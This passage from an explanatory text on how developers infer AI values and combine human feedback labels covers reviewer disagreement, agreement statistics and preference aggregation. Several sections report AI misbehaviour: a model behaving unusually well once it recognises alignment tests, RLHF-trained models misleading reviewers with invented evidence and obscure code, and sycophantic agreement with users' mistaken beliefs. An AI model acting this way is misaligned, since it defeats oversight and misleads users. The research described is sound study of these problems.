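The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. This is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The result for opposite preferences is firmer. Reversing both the preferences and the planner takes very little code, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that made the sensible explanation artificially short.

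Labels can still be useful despite this argument. A developer can often use them to get an assistant to handle familiar requests correctly without knowing what it values. Problems arise when someone uses past behaviour to predict what the assistant will do in a new kind of case, or to tell the public what it cares about.

Armstrong and Mindermann say the way forward is to add what they call normative assumptions, which concern which preferences are likely and what counts as acting reasonably on them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often make the same ones. If the office assumes that its assistant understood the claimant's consent, the assistant's refusal to send her file counts against the privacy explanation. The office can test that assumption by asking the assistant who authorised the disclosure, or by rewording the consent several ways. Each test narrows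 the possible explanations, but also depends on further assumptions about how the assistant answers.

Looking inside the system may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident behaviour that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the program that produces the call would use her cards in the first and Bob's behaviour in the second. Reading the program would show which motive she has only if its variables mean what they appear to mean, and with a neural network, researchers have to work out those meanings themselves.

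It is similarly hard to tell reviewers' values from their mistakes. If they find fewer breaches when asked whether a rule was broken than when asked whether the features that would break it are present, they may care about not condemning people wrongly, or they may be overlooking some of those features. Balagopalan and colleagues say that their participants were not obviously making errors. Developers take a position on which explanation is right whether they "correct" the lenient labels or train on them unchanged.

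### Counting values in real conversations

Researchers can still describe the values that appear in a system's answers without claiming to know what produces them. Some record the system's stances on a fixed set of questions. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied how Anthropic's Claude models responded in ordinary use in *Values in the Wild*. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence an answer, such as "transparency" or "patient wellbeing".

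The researchers began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A Claude model removed those that were mainly factual, which left 308,210. Another Claude model read each remaining conversation and named the values stated or implied in the assistant's answers. For privacy reasons, no human read the conversations in the sample. The researchers then grouped the names into a hierarchy and tested which values appeared unusually often with which tasks.

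This produced 3,307 differently named values, an average of four per conversation. The most common was helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, followed by professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Others depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The researchers also found a few rare values, including "dominance" and "amorality", in conversations where users might have bypassed the model's safeguards.

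Six people checked the method on 80 other conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the extracted values to match their own view in 98.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the checkers saw the values the model had extracted and decided whether they were reasonable, which is easier than naming the values independently and comparing the results. The researchers also did not measure how much the checkers agreed with each other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be biased toward finding helpfulness in another Claude model's answers.

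The checkers had particular trouble with text that the assistant wrote on a user's behalf. If Claude composes a prayer, religious devotion shapes the words and so counts as an expressed value under the study's definition, but it would be odd to conclude that Claude is devout. The study also found that when a user expressed a value in a supportive exchange, the assistant repeated it 20.1% of the time. Some of the values it counts therefore reflect the assistant adapting to the user, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate or sycophantic.

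The benefits office could use the same method to find which considerations its assistant mentions and where. But a classifier would probably label a refusal to release data "privacy", the usual name for such behaviour, even if the assistant were avoiding liability. High agreement between the classifier and human checkers would show that they describe the refusal in the same way. The office would still need the test with the claimant's own file to move from this expressed value to an attributed one.

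### Logs and staged tests

A developer can wait for the decisive request to appear in the logs or write it as a test. Writing a test is quicker, but the system may behave differently if it recognises the situation as artificial. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model identified many of the company's alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well after saying so. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This was one developer studying its own model, so it gives no general estimate of the effect, but it is reason enough to treat a perfect score on an obviously staged test as weak evidence about ordinary use.

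Tests and logs also contain different requests. Sparrow's 8% failure rate came from people who were trying to make it fail, so it doesn't estimate the rate in normal conversations. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied. It stated ethical principles openly more often when it resisted or redirected a user than when it simply helped. A test set full of provocative requests would therefore make the same model look much more preoccupied with ethics than a random sample of its logs would.

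Logs come closer to showing how people are treated, but they don't exist before release and may never contain rare but important cases. The benefits office could combine the two by taking a real claimant's letter, removing identifying details, and changing only whether she has consented to the disclosure. It should run each version several times, since the assistant's answers can vary. It could also run some unaltered letters through the same test and compare the answers with those the same version of the assistant gave the original claimants. If they differ by more than the usual variation, something about the test is changing the assistant's behaviour, and the office shouldn't rely on its answers to the altered letters.

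## What happens when reviewers disagree?

Suppose the benefits office shows the refusal over the missing payslip to its ten reviewers, and six label it acceptable and four unacceptable. One of the four clicked the wrong button. Another thought the label was meant to cover the whole exchange, including the claimant's own message. A third couldn't open the claimant's file and guessed that the payslip was in it. The fourth read everything and believes that an office should phone claimants before refusing them anything.

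The stored labels show only a 6–4 split, but each of these reviewers needs a different response. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, recommend better training and quality control for slips, clearer wording for ambiguous rules, and deliberation about whose views to include where values differ. A reviewer who lacks context needs the file. It can be hard to tell an unclear rule from a difference in values, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If the office adds a sentence saying that a refusal without a telephone call is acceptable, the fourth reviewer may change her label even though her own view of the refusal is the same.

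### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of outputs on which two reviewers agree. It can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will usually agree whether or not they read the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but handed out labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 decisions:

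| | Reviewer 2 accepts | Reviewer 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Reviewer 1 rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 of 100 decisions, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, which most people would consider poor.

Now suppose the two still disagree on 15 decisions, but both accept 45 and both reject 40. Chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70. So kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree, if nearly all of an office's decisions are acceptable. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) lists several published criticisms of agreement statistics, including this sensitivity to lopsided data and the difficulty of comparing values between experiments.

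Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, with missing labels and with ordered scales such as 1 to 5. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels on the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. For the table above, alpha is also 0.32.

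Low agreement can also come from the question itself. If every output divided careful reviewers 60 to 40, two labels on the same output would differ as often as two labels on different outputs. Alpha would then be about zero, even if every reviewer would give the same answers tomorrow. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, since reviewers can share a mistake.

Low agreement scores are common for questions about harm and respect. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a kappa of only 0.46 between two expert moderators of online comments. Clearer definitions help somewhat. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, asked crowdworkers to label online comments for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across these qualities in the first pilot, and from 0.12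 to 0.43 in the second, which used refined definitions. Much disagreement remained, and because the pilots ran one after the other, better wording may not explain the whole improvement.

### Who disagrees with whom

Developers often keep only one combined label per output, so no one can find out who dissented. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that methods often treated preferences as stable, universal and objective. A few research teams have instead published every reviewer's labels.

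For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 reviewers for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Each remaining reviewer answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and any yes counted as an "unsafe" label from that reviewer. About 60% of the labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

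An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the reviewers' majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the majority's was. The reviewers were much more lenient than the experts, even though counting any single "yes" should make reviewers look strict. The experts also write the guidelines for such work and may apply a lower threshold for harm, so the gap doesn't show that the reviewers were careless.

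Demographic differences explain little of the disagreement among DICES reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) divides these reviewers into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Agreement within the groups ranges from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 across all reviewers. If each group shared a distinct view, its members would agree with each other much more than the whole pool does. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also found that demographic traits predicted DICES labels only weakly, although they predicted labels for toxic comments better.

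Small differences between groups can still be real. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured polarisation, meaning how far labels cluster around separate answers, in DICES and two collections of labelled online comments. Gender and race consistently explained some of it, and differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious reviewers. Broad categories may also hide narrower groups with more in common. For AI-generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) divides agreement within a group by agreement between the group and everyone else. The ratio was 1.03 for the youngest generation as a whole, but 1.38 for its Black members and 1.19 for its white members.

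Demographic groups also give similar answers to some questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to choose between two actions in each of many situations. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. Groups with similar averages may still disagree about particular situations, but the result is a reason not to assume that every disagreement follows demographic lines. If the benefits office hired one reviewer from each group, it would mostly learn what those individuals thought.

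Which model is rated best can depend on who does the rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about their values or about controversial subjects. Participants usually saw answers from four models and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. This is partly because people asked different things, but some participants of different backgrounds preferred different answers even when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

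The PRISM team then simulated letting 100 randomly drawn people choose one model for everyone. When it drew only men, the chosen models tended to suit everyone else less well. When it drew only white Americans, the chosen models suited the US population slightly better on average than those chosen by a representative sample, but suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was a US participant's favourite of the four on screen only 45% of the time. These are ratings of overall quality for models from 2023, so the rankings are out of date, but an average can still conceal a loss to a minority.

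Newer datasets include labels from a wider range of people. Meta's Community Alignment Dataset has 15,000 participants from five countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes recruiting by demographic group and adjusting the results to match census data. Wider recruitment changes whose labels are collected, but the developer still has to combine them.

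### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of comparisons between AI answers. Reviewers diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs that drew only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair:

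| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

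The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the original reviewers. They agreed moderately well with each other when sorting disagreements by cause, with a kappa of about 0.6. Mistakes in the answers contributed to a minority of disagreements, and most reflected differences in what people wanted from an answer. The proportions would probably differ for ethical labels. Safety and refusal style were among the causes in MultiPref, which includes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, but not in HelpSteer2.

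### What training does with a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. If the assistant starts out giving each answer equally often, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β), where β is the price of moving away from the starting system:

- With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the trained assistant gives A 60% of the time.
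- With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time.

Repeating the training from the new system would multiply the odds again.

Preserving the 60–40 split isn't obviously better for the people who receive the answers. If claimants divide as reviewers do, and the assistant gives the two answers in that proportion without knowing who is asking, a claimant gets the answer she prefers 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the assistant always gives A, the majority's answer, that rises to 60%, but the same 40% of claimants are disappointed every time. Neither result is satisfactory for a decision about a supplement. An assistant that refuses 60% of identical claims and grants the rest is unfair in a way that no reviewer asked for.

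This arithmetic also depends on the reward model having learned how reviewers split. A developer who records only the majority's choice enters the pair as a win for A, as if everyone had agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training reward models with 8 billion parameters. One model, trained on combined scores from HelpSteer2's five-point scale, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when reviewers agreed on the better one. The gap was 1.34 points when some reviewers strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

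Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. A reward model that recognised pairs that divided reviewers would give the two answers similar scores. The researchers tested how well standard reward models detected these pairs, using a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, whether they were trained on individual labels or only combined ones. So a real system may favour the majority's answer even more strongly than the 60–40 calculation suggests.

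AI judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a commonly used judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where reviewers were divided and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When reviewers disagreed about whether the assistant should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. Such a judge usually picks one side, so using it in place of reviewers hides their disagreement.

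### Pooled comparisons as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who want different things ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is each output's average chance of winning a comparison against the other outputs. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival a voter places below them. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model free to give each output any score.

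Add a third answer, C, to the example. Suppose 60% of reviewers rank the answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although most reviewers still prefer A to B. The rule has helped the minority, who put A last, but only because the developer included C. A developer can change which output wins by choosing which ones reviewers compare, even if nobody's opinion changes.

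Reviewers can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a third of the people who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known property of the Borda count. A single paid labeller has little to gain from misreporting, but an organised group of users might have more.

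The consequences are worse for a minority that cares strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, but the poorer users badly need the information. Suppose 80% of users value an answer without the information at 10 and one with it at 9, while the other 20% value them at 0 and 10. On average, including the information is worth 9.2 and leaving it out is worth 8. But when users compare the two answers, 80% choose the one without it. With β = 0.1, training would remove the information almost completely.

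A comparison doesn't record how much the reviewer cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it collects. They also proved that the problem disappears if differences between people act like random noise that is equally large for every output. The grant example doesn't meet that condition, because one group's needs matter for one particular piece of information.

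Numerical scores would capture some of how strongly reviewers feel, and averaging them would favour the grant information. But one reviewer's 9 may be another's 6, and people who exaggerate gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Other ways to combine labels

Majority vote works well when there is a right answer and reviewers make independent mistakes. If each of five reviewers is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't correct errors that most of them share, and it discards the minority's view when the disagreement is about values.

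A more refined approach estimates how reliable each reviewer is. The standard version, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with provisional answers, often from a majority vote. It then estimates how often each reviewer mistakes one label for another, recalculates the likely answers with more weight on the reliable reviewers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In a simple two-label case, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five reviewers who are each right 60% of the time and get 0.405 apiece.

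The method assumes that every output has one true label, which suits a question such as whether the letter gives the correct appeal period. But if a reviewer consistently objects to refusals without a telephone call and most of her colleagues don't, the model may estimate that she is unreliable and give her labels less weight, even on cases where she has noticed something important.

Developers can instead train a reward model to predict the whole range of reviewers' opinions. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict an average and a spread for each answer, and another to predict how many reviewers would give each score from 1 to 5. The best of these scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2 at detecting pairs of answers that divided reviewers, which is an improvement but still far from reliable. It predicted reviewers' choices about as accurately as standard models do.

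The developer must also decide how to use the predicted spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that judges each answer by the low end of its predicted range. They used Anthropic's comparisons, half of which concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without marking which was which for the reward model. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The cautious rule reduced this to 13.4%, because the harmlessness labels pulled down the low end of the range for harmful answers. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Caution makes sense when the worst outcome is a dangerous answer, but at the benefits office the same rule might teach the assistant to avoid anything contentious, including advice that some claimants need.

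Training a separate reward model for each group would keep a minority's preferences from being lost when labels are pooled, but it requires far more labels. If each model needs at least the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found necessary to do much better than chance, 13 groups need at least about 26,000. The developer also has to collect sensitive information about reviewers and decide which groups count, even though members of the same group often disagree. And if the assistant used a different model for each claimant's group, the office would apply different standards to people in the same position.

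Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, which Oesterling and colleagues discuss, predicts how individual reviewers would label an output. The developer chooses a jury, for example one in which half the members have claimed benefits, and uses its predicted verdict. This makes explicit whose judgments count, and the office can see how a different jury would have decided. But the predictions will be weakest for people with few labels in the data, and someone still has to choose the jurors.

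The choice also matters for AI judges. *AltRA-Test* checked whether language models could replace human reviewers on DICES. Four models passed against panels drawn from the whole pool, but only one of them also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three had limited failures, and two of them failed only in the Latinx group.

A developer can also protect the worst-off group by choosing the system with the highest minimum group average. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version of this, called MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. In the grant example, leaving the information out gives the poorer users 0, while including it gives both groups at least 9, so the developer would choose a system that includes it.

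That calculation requires comparable numbers for the two groups. Rewards learned from comparisons contain an arbitrary constant, so the office can't tell from them alone which group is worse off. Absolute labels are more useful here because the office can compare the share of each group that considers a letter acceptable. Even then, a very small group with unusual demands could determine the outcome for everyone.

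### Which disagreements are worth keeping

A developer could object that a system shouldn't learn from minority labels that are wrong, and there is good evidence that many are. Aroyo and colleagues removed about 15% of their DICES reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues linked 14% of disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other to errors in the answers, which reviewers may miss or weigh differently. If four of the office's ten reviewers wrongly believe that claimants must wait thirty days to appeal, the office should correct them rather than train the assistant to repeat the rule 40% of the time, which wouldn't respect anyone's values.

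The developer needs evidence of an error beyond a reviewer being outvoted. As *AltRA-Test* notes, the labels' diversity alone doesn't distinguish a minority view from noise. The office can check a label against the appeal rules, look at how long the reviewer took, or show her the same case again without her earlier answer. If she reverses herself an hour later, she was probably unsure or careless, but if she gives the same answer and points to the missing telephone call, the label probably reflects her actual view.

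The reasons reviewers give for their labels are informative but not conclusive. Oesterling and colleagues caution that asking for reasons is expensive and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They instead fit a simple rule to each reviewer's past labels, based on which of 483 topics, such as weapons or drugs, appear in a text. The rules predicted more than 80% of labels in tests where language models acted as the reviewers. The researchers then applied the method to human labels in DICES to look for misunderstood instructions and differences between groups. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error in DICES needs more work.

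A developer may have good reason not to train on a reviewer's labels even if they are sincere. Sang and Stanton describe research by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were more likely to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech, and less likely to see it as a hate crime. Such people may label carefully and consistently, in which case a reliability score would not show anything wrong with their labels. The developer can keep those labels in its records, but it has to justify leaving them out of training by its labelling standard.

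## Which errors do reviewers share?

When five reviewers each mislabel 20% of the benefits office's decisions, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 6% only if their mistakes are independent. That figure is the probability that at least three of them slip on the same decision:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If 25 reviewers each mislabel 20% of decisions independently, their majority label is wrong on about 0.04% of decisions. But if they all mislabel the same 20%, the majority is wrong on 20%, however many reviewers there are. Averaging labels therefore reduces noise, which comes from independent mistakes, but not reviewer bias, an error in one direction that many reviewers share.

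Agreement scores can hide the difference between independent and shared mistakes. Two reviewers give the same label on 68% of decisions if their mistakes are independent, and on all of them if their mistakes are identical.

Training can also exaggerate a slight shared preference, as it did with the 60–40 split. Suppose 55% of reviewers prefer a letter that goes along with a claimant's mistaken belief, and 45% prefer one that corrects it. If an assistant starts out writing each letter half the time, training with β = 0.1 leads it to write the agreeing letter 88% of the time. Adding reviewers would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the exaggeration.

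In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. They prove that the shift also depends on the starting system. If the assistant agreed with the mistake in 1% of letters before training, the labels above would raise that to about 7%. They also show that when β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

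### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and closeness to the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the reviewer's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. The reviewers had written the user's side of these conversations, so this is close to a preference for agreement with their own views, though they may not have believed everything they typed.

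Sharma and colleagues also tested reviewers other than the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and had five crowdworkers per misconception choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that defended it, without looking anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise. The false answers were unusually good because the researchers had told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore measures how well people resist well-crafted falsehoods rather than how often they reward ordinary flattery.

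Newer work suggests that the preference depends heavily on who is labelling and what the instructions ask. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is no fault. At Meta, they used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to Anthropic's comparisons, to votes from Chatbot Arena (a public website where users choose between two models' answers) and to Meta's Community Alignment Dataset:

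| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column shows "more" minus "less" for claims the grader considered wrong. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured agreement, while Meta's reviewers slightly favoured correction. The three collections differ in their reviewers, instructions and requests, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. The result still weakens the common explanation that people simply reward flattery.

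### Confident, long and persuasive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many mistakes reviewers notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found errors in these shares of answers:

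| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone and acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges, so the exact rates are uncertain. The pattern is worrying for the benefits office, because a reviewer may be less likely to look up the rule when a letter flatly states a thirty-day wait than when it hedges.

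Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad impression on one question can affect reviewers' answers to another. They showed reviewers some answers to a different request. Reviewers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. In the same way, a curt but accurate letter might get a worse label for honesty.

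Reviewers' ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. This alone doesn't establish a bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Reviewers may also not be the only source of a length bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped at that rate carry no information about quality, so the preference for length probably came from the reward model itself.

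Reviewers can also approve a wrong answer because it is well argued. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose. When the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, the readers' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The students' acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, though the model was rewarded there for passing two simple tests, used as a stand-in for human judgement.

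In the three versions of the experiment, 71%, 76% and 90% of the reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the reviewers had not become lazier. The trained model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test a reviewer wrote.

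Most people would need much longer than three minutes to read the passages, and the models had only 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to unhurried reviewers or current assistants. The team did not vary the time limit, so the effect of time pressure is unknown. When the team rewarded the model directly for correct answers in another run, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused much of the problem.

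### Who does the labelling

Reviewers may also share assumptions because of who they are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a finding by Sap and colleagues that reviewers' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label toxic. Sang and Stanton describe one consequence, which Davidson and colleagues found in classifiers trained on hate-speech and abuse labels. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English much more often than expected. If most reviewers misread a dialect, the few who know it will look like outliers, and a majority vote will overrule them.

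This is compatible with the earlier finding that demographic traits explain little of the disagreement in DICES, because an assumption that everyone in the pool shares produces no disagreement. Only people outside the pool can reveal such an assumption, and published datasets have tended to leave many of them out. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

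Hiring reviewers in more countries may not be enough to prevent shared errors. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that many reviewers already live in poorer countries but apply categories that Western companies set in the instructions, with little opportunity to question them. They draw on studies of working conditions and don't estimate the effect on labels. Their argument suggests that a diverse pool of reviewers could still produce labels that reflect one company's view of fairness, especially if reviewers depend on the company's approval for their next job.

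Recruitment rules and pay can narrow the pool further. Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers whose previous clients had approved all their work. This rule excludes careless people, but it could also exclude someone whose honest labels a client rejected. Wen and colleagues paid readers twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. That makes sense when judgements can be checked against an answer key, but the same bonus for fairness labels would pay reviewers to guess the office's existing view.

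Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that reviewers who spend weeks on distressing material might start to favour emotionally intense, validating answers. If people at the same vendor work under the same strain, their labels could shift together. Averaging would not remove a shift that affected most of them in the same direction, even if each person's state varied independently. They propose ways to test this but have not yet collected data.

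### How the set-up influences the verdict

The position of an option can affect people's choices without their noticing. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A developer can easily turn this shared error into noise by randomising the order of options for each reviewer.

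What reviewers read before answering a question can also influence their answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. Sang and Stanton cite a similar result by Ross and colleagues, in which reviewers who read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly adjusted their opinions to match it, though agreement among them remained low, with an alpha of 0.29. If the office puts a checklist before its fairness question, the checklist is likely to influence the answer.

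Asking reviewers to explain their labels is a weak safeguard. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a label reflects a considered view. The result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

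Showing reviewers an AI system's suggested label carries a particular risk, because everyone sees the same suggestion. Take the five reviewers who each err independently on 20% of decisions, and give them suggestions that are wrong on 10%. Assume they follow the suggestion half the time and otherwise judge as before:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's error rate | 20% | 15% |
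| Majority of 5 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Majority of 25 | 0.04% | 8.5% |

When reviewers see a suggested label, each reviewer can become more accurate while the majority vote becomes less accurate, because their mistakes fall on the same decisions. An office that reviews letters can measure the suggestion's effect by hiding it from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' labels on the same letters. If 30% reject a letter without a suggestion and 18% reject it after seeing "acceptable", the suggestion has lowered the rejection rate by 12 percentage points. A safer procedure is to record each reviewer's own label before showing the suggestion.

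### When a shared pattern counts as a bias

The office can check labels about appeal periods against the rules, but labels about fairness are harder to check. A claimant who complains that the payslip rule is unfair to people with irregular hours isn't making a factual error, so a reviewer who prefers a sympathetic reply may agree with her.

Developers can sometimes show that reviewers are biased without knowing which labels are correct. If reviewers' labels change with something they themselves consider irrelevant, some of the labels must be wrong by the reviewers' own standard. For example, the office could show two groups of reviewers the same refusal, changing only the claimant's surname. A consistent difference between the groups' labels would be strong evidence of bias.

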